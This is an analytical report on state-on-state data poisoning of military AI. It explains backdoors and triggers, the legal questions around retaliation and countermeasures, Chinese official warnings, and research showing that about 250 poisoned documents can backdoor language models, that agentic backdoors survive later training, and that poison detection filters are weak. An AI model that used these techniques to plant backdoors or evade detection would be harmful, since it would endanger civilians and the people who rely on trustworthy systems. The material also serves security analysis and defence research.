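# Data Poisoning Between Rival States: Does Attacking an Adversary's AI Invite the Same in Return?

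## What data poisoning is and how it could come back on the attacker

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the data an AI system learns from, or looks up while it works, so that the system behaves wrongly. The first known attack, in 2006, targeted a program that generated signatures for detecting computer worms, according to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025). Poisoning has since become a military issue because armed forces now rely on AI. Bresnick and Probasco report in *The Data Is the Target* (2026) that the United States uses a platform called the Maven Smart System for tasks that include targeting decisions in its conflict with Iran, and that Russia, China and Israel are adopting their own decision-support systems. A state could weaken a rival that depends on such systems by corrupting the data behind them, but the rival could do the same in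 return if the attacker depends on them too.

Lawyers have led the discussion since 2024, much of it on Articles of War, a forum of the Lieber Institute at West Point. In *"Attacking" Big Data* (2023), Gary Corn and Eric Jensen reviewed cyber operations that could hold back China's AI, and in 2024 they discussed the international law on data poisoning on the forum. In the forum's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, proposed covert American poisoning and warned of retaliation. In its *Year Ahead 2026* (2026), Samuel White, a legal scholar in Singapore, considered poisoning before a war begins.

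### How an AI system learns, and where bad data gets in

Suppose a country, State B, wants a program that recognises vehicles in photographs from its drones. Such a program, which sorts inputs into categories, is called a classifier. State B's engineers gather many thousands of photographs and label each one, for example as "tank", "missile launcher" or "civilian truck". The classifier begins as a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. It guesses a label for each photograph, and a formula measures how far the guess is from the engineers' label. The training software then adjusts the parameters to reduce the total error across all the photographs. After many rounds, the engineers test the classifier on photographs they held back from training.

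The training procedure does not check whether labels are true. It counts a false label towards the total error the same way as a correct one, and adjusts the parameters to fit both. A poisoner therefore needs only some influence over the examples, not access to the training software.

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn from text in much the same way, by predicting the next word and correcting the error, but they need far more material. NIST cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters would need 11 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nobody can read that much, so developers collect it automatically from the web. They then fine-tune the model, training it further on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples, and often adjust it again using people's ratings of its answers.

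Scraped web pages are the source most open to attackers, because anyone who can publish a page or edit a public encyclopedia can leave material that a developer's software may later collect. Some public image collections are only lists of web addresses, so the picture at an address can change after the list's compiler has looked at it. State B might instead buy its photographs or take them from a collection that several institutes share, but it then relies on other people's checks, which may have been skipped. Hershkovitz warns in *Data Poisoning Primer* (2026), a study for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, that one corrupt data broker can supply many customers at once.

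Labelling is tedious, so organisations often hand it to large numbers of outside workers. A few of them could mislabel chosen photographs while doing the rest of the job honestly. Bad labels are also common without an attack. Hershkovitz cites research on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, in which 25 to 35 percent of responses looked suspicious or unreliable. If State B mistook such carelessness for sabotage, that would be a false alarm. State B could also mistake data drift for sabotage, because accuracy falls when the world changes and the training data does not. In May 2025, American and allied security agencies issued guidance on AI data that listed drift as a main risk alongside malicious changes, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2025).

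Fine-tuning data is a narrower target than the open web, but the datasets are small, so each example has more influence on the model. State B could also take an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, and fine-tune it on its own photographs. A fault that someone hid in the original model may survive; NIST cites experiments in which such faults persisted through both fine-tuning and additional safety training. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft report, describes how attackers can use poisoned datasets and model files to subvert coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run software.

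Some data reaches a model only after training. Many language-model systems search a store of documents for each question and give the model what they find, a technique known as retrieval-augmented generation. If State B's analysts use such a system, a planted report can distort an answer even though the model itself is sound. NIST reserves the word "poisoning" for the training stage. Hershkovitz also applies it to planted documents, and this wider sense is more useful for attacks between states because the victim acts on a wrong answer in either case. The two kinds of attack also tend to overlap, because developers may later train on the same documents.

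An insider can avoid most of these obstacles. An employee or contractor with access to State B's collection could alter a few photographs directly, without waiting for a crawler to find anything.

How practical data poisoning is remains debatable. NIST says it is difficult in the real world because the attacker needs some control over training, but cites three documented cases, none involving a military system. In 2016, Twitter users corrupted Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, in less than 24 hours. At about the same time, spammers sent millions of emails to mistrain Gmail's spam filter. Somebody also submitted altered ransomware samples through VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware. All three systems kept learning from material that outsiders could submit, which a classifier on a closed military network need not do. Hershkovitz writes in the summary of his study that poisoning is no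 longer hypothetical, but in the body he calls attacks on the training stages of deployed language models largely theoretical.

### Three effects on one classifier

State A, the rival, wants State B's classifier to fail. The crudest approach is to reduce its accuracy across the board, which NIST calls availability poisoning. State A scatters false labels throughout the training data, and the finished classifier confuses tanks with buses and launchers with lorries. This may require corrupting a large share of the examples, and the damage usually shows up in the performance measures engineers ordinarily watch. State B would probably discover the problem before deployment and lose time and money. If it deployed the classifier anyway, the errors would harm civilians as well as State A's army.

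A more selective attack causes errors only on chosen targets. Hershkovitz gives the example of someone labeling pictures of enemy vehicles as "civilian trucks" so that the system under-reports threats. State A might do this only for its missile launchers. If 100 of State B's 10,000 test photographs show launchers, misreading all of them lowers overall accuracy by at most one percentage point. An engineer who looked only at the overall score could miss the problem, but scoring each type of vehicle separately would reveal it. *AutoDetect* (2025), a study of poisoning in military object detection, likewise says that extensive testing will expose a model that fails on an entire class. To avoid detection, State A would have to aim more narrowly, perhaps at one kind of launcher in one kind of terrain.

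An attacker can avoid detection during testing by using a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour learned from poisoned data that appears only when a particular input, the trigger, is present. For example, State A could arrange for some of State B's training photographs to show vehicles with a small painted mark, all labelled "civilian truck". The classifier learns to label vehicles with the mark as civilian trucks. It still identifies an unmarked launcher correctly, so it passes State B's tests, which contain no marked vehicles. Computer scientists demonstrated this kind of attack in 2017 by adding a small patch to images.

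A backdoor requires more of the attacker than the other effects do. State A must influence the training data and then, perhaps years later, put the mark on real launchers in view of State B's drones. In return, State A chooses when the classifier fails. This makes backdoors the natural choice for pre-positioning, which means planting a hidden weakness in peacetime for use in a later crisis or war. According to a result reported by NIST, a defender also cannot distinguish backdoors from natural features of the data without making some further assumption about the attack. If a classifier has wrongly learned to associate a certain stripe with lorries, an enemy may have planted the association, or many lorries in the training photographs may have happened to have that stripe.

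Camouflage can cause the same mistake without any poisoning. State A could cover its launchers with a pattern designed to mislead a finished classifier by exploiting weaknesses that remain even after training on clean data. Specialists call this evasion, and it can look much like poisoning. *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* (Kwik, 2024) considers a combatant whose eyewear is meant to defeat an enemy's AI, and specially made glasses can cause a face-recognition system to misidentify the wearer. Researchers have also used ordinary sunglasses to trigger a backdoor. An onlooker would see a person in sunglasses in both cases, but only the backdoor requires someone to tamper with the system beforehand.

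The difference between camouflage and poisoning matters a lot for what could come back on the attacker. Poison stays in the data, which other people may copy, sell or train on, whereas camouflage stays on the vehicle and changes nothing in State B's systems. White also distinguishes poisoning from what he calls a logic attack, which changes the algorithm.

### What it would mean for poisoning to "invite" poisoning

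Suppose State A has planted its backdoor, and two years later its own vehicle classifier starts labeling State B's launchers as civilian trucks. Retaliation by State B is the most obvious of several possible explanations.

A victim of data poisoning retaliates in kind, or mounts a mirror attack, when it poisons the attacker's own AI in return. The preconditions are demanding. State B must notice that something is wrong with its classifier, recognise the fault as sabotage, and work out who was responsible with enough confidence to act (attribution). It also needs a way into State A's data and a reason to prefer this reply to a diplomatic protest, a different sort of cyberattack or better defence. If any of these is missing, State B may be angry or suspicious, but it will not retaliate in kind.

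A state imitates when it adopts poisoning because it learned of the method or felt licensed to use it, whether or not it was itself a victim. State B could imitate State A, and so could a third country that read about the attack in a newspaper. Learning the method is the less plausible reason, since the techniques are already in the open literature. NIST counted more than 11,000 references on attacks against machine learning from 2021 to July 2024. A real operation by a major power would give other governments evidence that poisoning works on a guarded military system, which the literature lacks, and a precedent for trying it themselves.

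Self-contamination is harm to the attacker's own AI, or its allies' AI, from using the data it poisoned. It requires no hostile decision by anyone else. If State A slipped its marked photographs into a public collection, one of its own contractors might train on them. White observes that modern datasets are mixed, reused and shared between civilian and military users, which makes this risk worth taking seriously. State A could clean its own copies, since it knows what it planted, but it would be harder to warn every ally and supplier without revealing the operation.

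Parallel poisoning is poisoning that a rival would have carried out anyway. State B may have begun work on State A's data before State A touched State B's, but from outside this looks exactly like revenge. Conti describes poisoning as a reciprocal threat that adversaries "are actively developing." If that is right, the United States would face some poisoning even if it refrained from attacking, which counts against the idea that an American attack would be the cause.

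"Invites" is therefore a causal claim, and the test of it is what the rival would have done had it not been attacked. For poisoning by the rival, the effect of the first attack is the difference between two probabilities:

effect = P(rival poisons, if attacked) − P(rival poisons, if not attacked)

In a hypothetical case, State B has a 60 percent chance of poisoning State A's data if State A does nothing, and a 70 percent chance if State A attacks first. The attack therefore adds 10 percentage points. An observer who saw only the cases in which State A struck first would see State B poison State A's data seven times in ten, and might greatly overestimate the risk of provoking it. An attack could even lower the probability, if it frightened State B or forced it to move its specialists from offence to defence. Measuring only whether State B poisons data would also miss some effects, because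 an attack might leave the probability unchanged and still cause State B to act sooner or choose a more dangerous target.

Self-contamination is a separate case because it does not depend on the rival's choices. State A's contractor could not have trained on the marked photographs if State A had not created them. The causal link is clear in that example, but it is uncertain how often such harm occurs and how serious it is.

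Nobody can observe how the same rivalry would have gone without State A's attack, so evidence that the attack provoked State B has to be indirect. The order in which poisoning is discovered is a poor guide, because poisoned data can sit in a dataset for years before anyone uses or notices it. State A might find poison in the third year that State B planted in the first, before State B had an attack to retaliate against. The dates of State B's decisions are more useful. An order to corrupt State A's data that predates State A's operation would point to parallel poisoning. It would be much better evidence of retaliation if State B started, enlarged or redirected a programme soon after finding the backdoor.

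## The case for covert poisoning and what the law allows in return

In Articles of War in June 2025, Conti proposed that the United States covertly poison the military AI of rivals such as China and Russia while still at peace with them. He wanted American operations to go beyond retaliation, so he was arguing for striking first. A Chinese or Russian planner could use most of his reasons just as well.

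### Conti's argument

Conti considers poisoning relatively cheap for the attacker, while the damage would be costly for the victim to find and repair. He adds that this burden falls disproportionately on technologically advanced adversaries. He gives no figures, and by the same reasoning a poisoning attack on the United States would also impose a heavy burden, since few countries are more technologically advanced.

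Poisoning a guarded system would also take more effort than this suggests. Conti acknowledges that China and Russia check where their data comes from, look for anomalies and monitor how finished models behave. He thinks the surest way past these defences is an engineer inside the rival's programme, though he calls this the most difficult and riskiest method. An agency might spend years recruiting one such person. Leaving false material on the open web is easy, but that material may never reach a military classifier.

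Conti also values human agents because someone with direct access to a laboratory, a contractor or a data repository could introduce errors slowly, and he thinks the result would be "nearly impossible to attribute." In support, he cites the finding in Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds* that over 90 percent of Chinese AI doctoral students who come to the United States stay after graduating. But graduates who stay are not working in Chinese military laboratories, so the figure is weak evidence of access to them. Conti calls the pattern a risk as well as an opportunity.

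Conti stresses loss of trust as the main benefit. A military that doubts its targeting software may hesitate, overcorrect or go back to slower human judgement, and he counts this as a gain even if the enemy keeps using the system. Kwik argues similarly in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack* that random errors are often enough if the aim is to make the other side shut a system down, and that a whole fleet may run on the same compromised model.

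The aim of undermining an adversary's confidence in its AI conflicts with deniability. In the earlier example, State B will not lose confidence in its poisoned vehicle classifier until it notices something wrong, and then it will look for whoever was responsible. A backdoor that nobody finds stays deniable, but it doesn't reduce State B's confidence until State A uses it.

Conti finds legal authority for poisoning in Title 50 of the US Code, the part of American federal law on war and national defence. It defines covert action as an attempt by the American government to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad without openly acknowledging its role. Each operation requires a formal decision by the president, called a finding, and notice to Congress. Conti proposes that an intelligence agency lead the poisoning, with technical expertise from the Department of Defense. He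 cites as precedent the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound, in which several agencies worked together with military support. He also regards poisoning as a modern form of "preparation of the environment", the armed forces' term for secret work that makes a later operation easier.

These rules determine who in Washington must approve an operation and who must be told about it. They do not make the operation lawful towards China. Beijing will not see the finding, so the rules also give it no assurance about the operation's limits.

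Conti proposes that planners follow the main principles of the law of war as a matter of policy, although he does not think those principles bind them in peacetime. They would corrupt models that identify military vehicles, leave civilian systems alone, and design triggers to work only in defined military situations. He also cautions that corrupt labels "may statistically increase the likelihood of misidentification" but cannot guarantee it. That concession is fair, but it weakens his case, because a commander cannot plan a battle around a fault that may not appear.

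### Whether building offence and defence together would help

Conti warns that rivals could respond with poisoning of their own, and he thinks the United States is particularly vulnerable because its military and related programmes rely on open-source, commercial and foreign data. A rival might corrupt terrain data so that surveillance software misreads a battlefield, or cause a logistics program to give critical supplies a low priority. As an example of this exposure, Kwik notes that the Pentagon has used gig-economy workers to label data for its drones. If the United States is more vulnerable than its rivals, it could strike first, succeed, and still lose more in the retaliation than it gained from the attack.

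Conti's remedy is to pair technical protections, such as adversarial training and blockchain verification, with a covert doctrine for attack. This makes some sense, because people who design poisoned data learn what it looks like and could advise the engineers who protect American systems. But both protections leave gaps. Adversarial training, in which engineers train a model on deliberately misleading inputs, mainly helps against inputs disguised to fool the finished model. A blockchain can show that nobody has changed a photograph's label since it was recorded, but it cannot show that the label was true.

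The United States could also protect its own AI without poisoning anyone else's. IC3's *AI Data Security* (2025), the American and allied guidance of May 2025, sets out good practice for protecting the data used to train and run AI. The work will be slow. Writing in War on the Rocks, a national-security publication, in 2026, Fedasiuk called the global supply chain for AI software incredibly difficult to audit. Models have tens of billions of parameters that nobody can easily inspect for anomalies, and software contributors can remain anonymous.

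Offence and defence can even conflict. Suppose an American agency discovers a way to hide poison that current checks miss. Warning American developers would protect them, but the warning would probably reach Chinese developers too, and the agency would lose a weapon. Intelligence agencies have long faced this choice with ordinary software flaws.

A secret capability would also do little to deter a rival, which cannot weigh a threat it does not know about. Conti's remedy could limit the damage from retaliation if the defence were in place before the attack, but it would not make retaliation less likely.

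### Would poisoning break international law?

In a 2024 post for the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, based on their earlier chapter, Corn and Jensen asked whether the United States could lawfully sabotage the data behind China's AI, a question that Title 50 leaves open. They were interested in China's mass collection of data, an advantage that poisoning might offset. They concluded that international law would not rule out such operations, but added that they were "not advocating for such actions."

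Corn and Jensen considered whether China had done anything to which the United States could lawfully respond. The UN Charter permits force in self-defence against an armed attack, which they take to include an imminent one, and they thought it extremely unlikely that developing AI would qualify. In most cases, developing AI would not be unlawful interference in American affairs either, so it would give the United States no ground for countermeasures. Defense One (2026) reported that American agencies have since accused Chinese companies of copying American models, likely with Beijing's awareness, but awareness alone would not normally make the copying an act of the Chinese state. American poisoning would therefore have to be lawful in its own right, because it could not be justified as a response to something China had done.

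Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits states from using force against each other. Corn and Jensen thought data poisoning was unlikely to count as force, but left open whether other cyber sabotage might. They noted that many people considered Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, a use of force, although no state had officially called it one. They also pointed out that states have often used sabotage in peacetime. In the Farewell affair, for example, they say the United States passed rigged software to the Soviet Union.

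An operation that falls short of force can still be a prohibited intervention if it is coercive and concerns matters that each state is entitled to decide for itself, which lawyers call the *domaine réservé*. Whether the data is public or private may affect whether the operation concerns such matters, but Corn and Jensen see little bearing on coercion. They judge coercion by the intended outcome rather than by the corruption of data itself, so an operation may be coercive if the United States means to dictate China's actions or deprive it of a protected prerogative.

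This test favours State A in the case of the classifier. Making the software overlook launchers weakens State B's army but does not force State B's government to adopt any policy. The result might be different if State A corrupted the records State B uses to set taxes and offered to stop only if State B left an alliance. Many real operations would fall between these examples, and Corn and Jensen admit that little state practice exists to settle them.

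Covert poisoning may also violate a state's sovereignty. France, the Netherlands and some other states hold that a cyber operation can do this without force or coercion, while the British government said in 2018 that it saw no such separate rule. Corn and Jensen covered sovereignty in their full chapter, but in the shorter post they base their conclusions on the rules about force and intervention. On the French view, secretly altering photographs on a server in State B could be unlawful whatever State A hoped to achieve. State B would have a weaker complaint if its crawler had collected false photographs that State A had posted on State A's own website.

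### What the victim may do in return

This reasoning applies to every state. If American poisoning of Chinese data breaks no rule, then neither does Chinese poisoning of similar American data, and the victim has suffered no legal wrong. The victim may respond with retorsion, which means acts that are unfriendly but lawful, such as expelling diplomats. It may also poison the attacker's data, since that is equally lawful. A government that adopts the permissive view so that it can poison its rivals' data therefore gives them a legal argument for doing the same, even if they have not been attacked.

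Some rivals may not need encouragement to poison each other's data. In *Big Data as a National Security Issue* (2024), Paul Stephan writes that the United States and its adversaries already invade each other's big data, both to spy and to damage the capabilities that depend on it. Stephan had been special counsel to the Pentagon's general counsel, though he says he draws on no classified material. His claim concerns large data collections in general, so it is only indirect evidence of poisoning. If he is right, much of what looks like retaliation may be poisoning that each side would have done anyway.

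If the first attack was unlawful, the victim may also take countermeasures, which are acts that would otherwise be unlawful but that international law permits in response to another state's unlawful act. Countermeasures must not involve force. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the other main conditions in its 2001 articles on state responsibility, and poisoning is hard to reconcile with most of them.

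State B may direct a countermeasure only at the state responsible for the original wrong. It therefore has to identify that state before it acts, and if it blames the wrong country, its own poisoning may be unlawful. Even against the right state, a countermeasure does not excuse a breach of State B's duties to other countries. Poisoning a dataset that State A shares with an ally could therefore wrong the ally.

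A countermeasure must aim to make State A stop and repair the harm, not to punish it. Repair might mean telling State B which photographs it altered. State B must ordinarily ask State A to do these things, give notice that it intends to take countermeasures, and offer to negotiate, although it may take urgent steps to protect its rights. Notice would ruin most poisoning operations, because State A would lock down and check its datasets. Britain's attorney general argued in 2018 that a state need not always give notice when it responds to a covert cyber intrusion. That view would remove one obstacle, but a secret backdoor would still not make State A change its behaviour, because State A would not know about it.

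The response must also be proportionate to the injury, taking into account how serious the wrong was. State B may not know how much harm State A's poison did. It also cannot easily predict the effect of its own, because other engineers may copy the data, combine it with better data or never use it.

Reversibility is the hardest condition to meet. State B should, as far as possible, choose a measure that lets it resume its obligations once State A complies. A suspended trade concession is easy to restore, but White writes in Articles of War that poisoned data embedded in a model can be "extremely difficult, or impossible, to fully remove." State B could hand over a list of the photographs it had corrupted, and State A could retrain its classifier without them. That would work only if the list were complete, State A believed it, and someone could trace every other model trained on the same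 photographs. State B could instead promise never to use the trigger, but anyone else who found the hidden weakness could still exploit it.

Some kinds of poisoning come closer to meeting the condition. If State B plants a false report in a store that State A's analysts search, deleting the report ends most of the effect, though it doesn't undo decisions the analysts have already made. The words "as far as possible" are also open to interpretation. But a victim that wanted to stay within the law would nearly always have a better option than poisoning a model.

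The permissive reading therefore makes retaliation in kind easier to justify. If poisoning is lawful, State B can reply in kind without giving notice, proving who attacked it or planning how to undo the damage, all of which it must do if poisoning is unlawful. This difference will matter only to governments that take legal advice seriously when they plan covert operations, and those governments can disagree about which reading is correct.

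### Civilian harm and who answers for it

The law of war requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from fighters, avoid excessive civilian harm and take precautions. White objects that it applies only once an armed conflict exists, and a poisoner may finish the work years earlier. If the corrupted system kills someone during a later war, the law governs how its owner used it, but not the original poisoning. Human rights law may apply in peacetime, but White thinks its limits abroad and the difficulty of attribution leave much of this activity unregulated.

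He contrasts poisoning with sabotaging an armoured vehicle's fuel, which has limited consequences for civilians. Because civilian and military users share datasets, poison meant for a military project may reach civilian infrastructure or humanitarian work. This is a serious problem for Conti's promise to affect only military systems.

White suggests applying the Martens Clause, a provision in the treaties on war that appeals to principles of humanity in cases the treaties do not cover. A government would then have to consider whether harm to civilians was foreseeable, how essential the affected systems were, and whether it could control and reverse the effects. White concedes that the orthodox view confines the clause to armed conflict, and that applying it would not supply precise rules or solve the problems of attribution and enforcement. The clause might influence a legal adviser who already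 had doubts, but it would be a weak restraint on an agency determined to go ahead.

Other specialists have more confidence in existing law. Emily Bobenrieth, a US Army lawyer, reported in the Lieber Institute's *Gaps and Seams in the Law of Armed Conflict* (2025) that an expert panel had concluded that AI makes states' obligations more complex but may not change how the law applies. The panel also concluded that commanders must watch for signs that a system is behaving in unintended ways, which poisoning can cause. But it was discussing armed conflict, where White also thinks the law works reasonably well, and his complaint is about how the law applies in the years before a conflict.

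Suppose State B's drone destroys a bus during a war after State A has poisoned its data. State B fired, but the poisoning may have caused the error. Kwik decides who is responsible mainly by asking what State A could foresee. The law of war defines an "attack" as an act of violence and requires whoever carries one out to take precautions to protect civilians. Corrupting data is not itself violent, but lawyers increasingly treat an operation as an attack if its effects are violent.

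Kwik would treat State A as the attacker if it poisoned the classifier to make State B fire on civilians or on State B's own troops. If State A instead wanted State B to waste ammunition and did not care what it hit, Kwik would hold State A responsible if it could reasonably have foreseen the harm. He goes further than the *Oslo Manual* (2020), an expert statement of the law, which suggests that the system's user keeps the attacker's duties unless the person interfering intended the harm. Kwik reasons that the user often cannot detect the manipulation in time, so civilians would lose protection if State A had no duty to consider them.

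If State A merely makes the classifier less accurate, Kwik thinks the operation is less likely to count as an attack, because State A may be unable to foresee when or where State B will use the classifier. A backdoor is more likely to count, because State A chooses when the error occurs. However, the backdoor in the running example makes launchers look like civilian trucks, which prevents State B from firing. Kwik would not generally call that an attack, although he notes that a broader definition could include serious damage to an enemy's military capacity.

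The false "civilian" label raises a separate question about perfidy, which includes pretending to have protected status in order to betray an enemy's trust. Kwik favors the view that only a human can be deceived in this sense, since software merely runs its programming. The case for perfidy would be stronger if an officer cancelled a strike because of the label.

State B still has a duty to test and monitor its systems, and it has a weaker excuse if it recklessly trained them on unsafe data. Both states may therefore be at fault, and Kwik fears that unclear rules will let each accuse the other of being the attacker while both deny responsibility. Conti similarly expects that if a corrupted system harms civilians, its owner may try to shift the blame to the United States, especially if it finds evidence of interference. That accusation could give the owner a public reason to retaliate, whether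 or not the poison caused the harm.

### What China and Russia have said

China's Ministry of State Security, the country's main civilian intelligence agency, has warned about data poisoning since at least November 2023, when Global Times, a state-run newspaper, reported that the ministry had listed it among the dangers of AI. In July 2025 the ministry said that biased data or manipulated algorithms could help "anti-China hostile forces abroad" incite unrest, according to Global Times (2025). Its next warning, in August, was mostly about false and low-quality material. *Polluted data poses risk to AI safety, ministry says* (Zou, 2025) reports that the ministry cited research in which 0.01 percent of false text increased harmful outputs by 11.2 percent.

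The ministry issued a more pointed notice on 21 April 2026, which Trivium China (2026), a research firm, summed up as "Model security is national security." Huanqiu's *污染数据、操控榜单 你信任的AI可能已被“投毒”!* ("Polluted data, manipulated rankings: the AI you trust may already have been 'poisoned'") carries the text, which describes backdoors as well as false web pages, says poisoning may even involve espionage, and warns that foreign forces could easily exploit the trade. In July, Sina's *你每天用的AI，可能被“投毒”了* (2026) ("The AI you use every day may have been 'poisoned'") carried further ministry material, which says hostile forces abroad "may" use poisoning to spread political rumours and lists damage to China's "data sovereignty" among the risks. The warning names no country and does not allege that a foreign government has poisoned a Chinese military system.

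Much of the Chinese discussion concerns advertising. China Media Project's *AI Poisoning* (2026) describes a demonstration for the state broadcaster CCTV in which an industry insider made up a smartwatch and flooded the web with fake reviews until chatbots recommended it. The official response has been largely domestic. MLex's *China broadens AI cleanup campaign to target new security risks* (2026) reports that China's internet regulator included data poisoning in a four-month enforcement campaign in spring 2026. In June, The Star's *Leaks and backdoors* (2026) reported that the security ministry had also warned of leaks from the services that Chinese developers use to reach American models.

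The minister, Chen Yixin, sounded less defensive in an April 2026 editorial, which called for a shift from "reactive response" towards "early warning, rapid response, and proactive shaping" (translated by Trivium China, 2026). Chen was writing about national security as a whole, so the phrase is poor evidence of any plan to poison foreign AI.

Some Chinese commentators use the word "poisoning" broadly, which increases the risk of a false alarm. Zhang Xi, a cybersecurity professor in Beijing, gave Zou the example of foreign models that produced separatist content about Tibet. Such a model could easily have learned that content from ordinary foreign writing, without any tampering. Zhang also said that Chinese-language material makes up only 1.3 percent of the world's large-model datasets, which makes an innocent explanation more plausible. Shen Yang, a professor at Tsinghua University, told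 Zou that malicious acts are usually isolated rather than coordinated.

The ministry's mention of data sovereignty is consistent with China's broad view of sovereignty in cyberspace, though it is not a formal claim that foreign poisoning breaks international law. An American lawyer who followed Corn and Jensen could conclude that a carefully designed operation broke no rule, while Chinese officials could regard the same operation as a violation that entitled them to countermeasures.

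Russia has for years called for a binding treaty on information security. In 2015 it joined China and the United States in a UN expert report that urged states to seek to prevent the use of "harmful hidden functions" in information technology. A backdoor planted in another country's model fits that description. The report's norms are voluntary, so a breach would not by itself entitle the victim to take countermeasures. But any of the three governments would act against its own stated commitment by carrying out the kind of operation Conti recommends.

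## What poisoning costs the attacker and the defender

Conti claimed that poisoning costs the attacker little and the victim a great deal, but he gave no figures. Researchers have measured parts of both costs, nearly always on models they trained themselves. Their results suggest that an attacker needs surprisingly little poisoned data, but the cost of getting it into a rival's military system is still mostly unknown.

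### How much poison an attack needs

Earlier experiments assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 percent. On that assumption, large models are hard to poison because they train on so much text that even a small share is many documents. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of poisoned documents matters far more than their share.

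Researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. The documents were meant to create a backdoor that made a model write gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers measured success by perplexity, or how unpredictable a text is. An increase of 50 indicates noticeable gibberish, and the increase in the poisoned models exceeded 200.

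The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035 percent of the training text for a model with 600 million parameters and 0.00016 percent for one with 13 billion. If the attacker had needed to poison 0.1 percent of the training text, the larger model would have required about 155,000 documents of the same length. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the smaller share of poisoned text.

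They saw the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed how many poisoned examples it took to create the backdoor.

Gibberish output is easy to measure, but a state would usually want the model to make a specific mistake. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into a useful assistant, and they say they did not demonstrate a complete attack. Another backdoor they tried, which switched the model's output from English to German, slowly weakened as they continued training on clean text.

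Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a backdoor planted during pretraining survives later training on clean data. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1 percent of which were poisoned to make the eventual agent run an attacker's command. They then turned each model into a computer-operating agent using only clean data. They gave the agent 32 attempts at each test prompt and counted a success if at least one attempt produced the command. In the largest model, the backdoor worked on 92.7 percent of prompts when the trigger was ordinary text likely to appear on the victim's own computers, but on only 10.5 percent when it was a rare string that someone had to place in front of the agent. Without the trigger, the agents almost never produced the command, and they did as well as unpoisoned agents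 on tests of ability.

This attack was much more useful than one that makes a model produce gibberish, but it needed much more poison. In this experiment, a poisoning rate of 0.1 percent meant about 500,000 documents, 2,000 times as many as Souly and colleagues needed. With 2,500 documents and the rare trigger, the largest model produced the command on 1.4 percent of prompts, though that figure comes from a single training run. That rate might be enough for an attacker who can try thousands of times, but not for a commander who needs a particular drone to fail at a particular time.

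An attacker must also get the documents into the training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a comment planted on a random web page would reach a language model. Of about 182,000 pages, 3.4 percent had comment sections. In simulations, 71.9 percent of planted comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5 percent of those passed the filters developers use to discard poor material. Multiplying these rates gives a success rate of about 0.13 percent, so an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to place 250 documents. The paper gives a range of 100,000 to a million. Automated posting could reach that many pages, but the campaign would be hard to hide. The estimate is based on one public set of filters, and the leading developers may use stricter ones.

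Graf and colleagues then tested whether such poisoning lasts after fine-tuning on clean examples. They biased models towards one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus. In their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, a poisoning rate of 0.1 percent raised the preference for the attacker's choice from 52.5 to 71.5 percent. After fine-tuning, that preference fell to 54.0 percent, compared with 51.3 percent for a clean model. The larger models kept less than 15 percent of the effect, while the smallest kept about 40 percent.

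Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend, with success rising from 13 percent in their smallest model to 93 percent in their largest. The most likely explanation is that the poison in the two studies taught different things. Clean fine-tuning gives a model many chances to unlearn a general bias, but it may not change how the model reacts to a trigger that the clean examples do not contain. Neither team tested this explanation, so neither trend is a reliable guide to the much larger models that governments now use.

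Attacks on smaller targets can require even fewer resources. The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites earlier work in which an attacker could poison 0.01 percent of LAION-400M, a public collection of some 400 million captioned images, for about $60. It also cites an attack on systems that look up documents, in which planting five documents per question produced the attacker's answer more than 90 percent of the time. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), 90 poisoned fine-tuning examples gave an average success rate of 91 percent. The trigger was the length of the input, so a defender would not find it by searching for suspicious words.

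### What the defender has to do

State B can try to remove poisoned examples before training. But it has to examine all the data, while the attacker chooses a few examples and can make them look ordinary.

Improta (2025), in *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators*, tested three ways of finding poisoned examples in training data for AI code generators. The poisoned examples contained working but insecure code and no trigger that could reveal them. Two of the methods look for unusual patterns in how a trained model represents each example. Their best scores were 0.34 and 0.40, where 1 means catching all the poison without flagging anything clean. They reached these scores only when a fifth of the data was poisoned, far more than a sensible attacker would use.

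The third method, a program that checks code for known security flaws, did better. With 60 poisoned examples in a set of about 1,200, it caught 35 and wrongly flagged 80 clean ones. On a clean set it flagged 91 examples, which a nervous government could mistake for an attack. The models and dataset were small, and Improta warns that the results may not hold for larger systems.

When poisoned documents are rare, even a decent filter flags far more clean documents than poisoned ones. Suppose State B has a million documents, 250 of them poisoned, and a filter with the same error rates as the code checker. The filter would catch about 146 poisoned documents and flag about 70,000 clean ones. State B would have to discard all the flagged documents or pay people to read them. But only about 104 poisoned documents would remain, close to the number that failed in Souly and colleagues' experiment,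 so State A would have to plant more.

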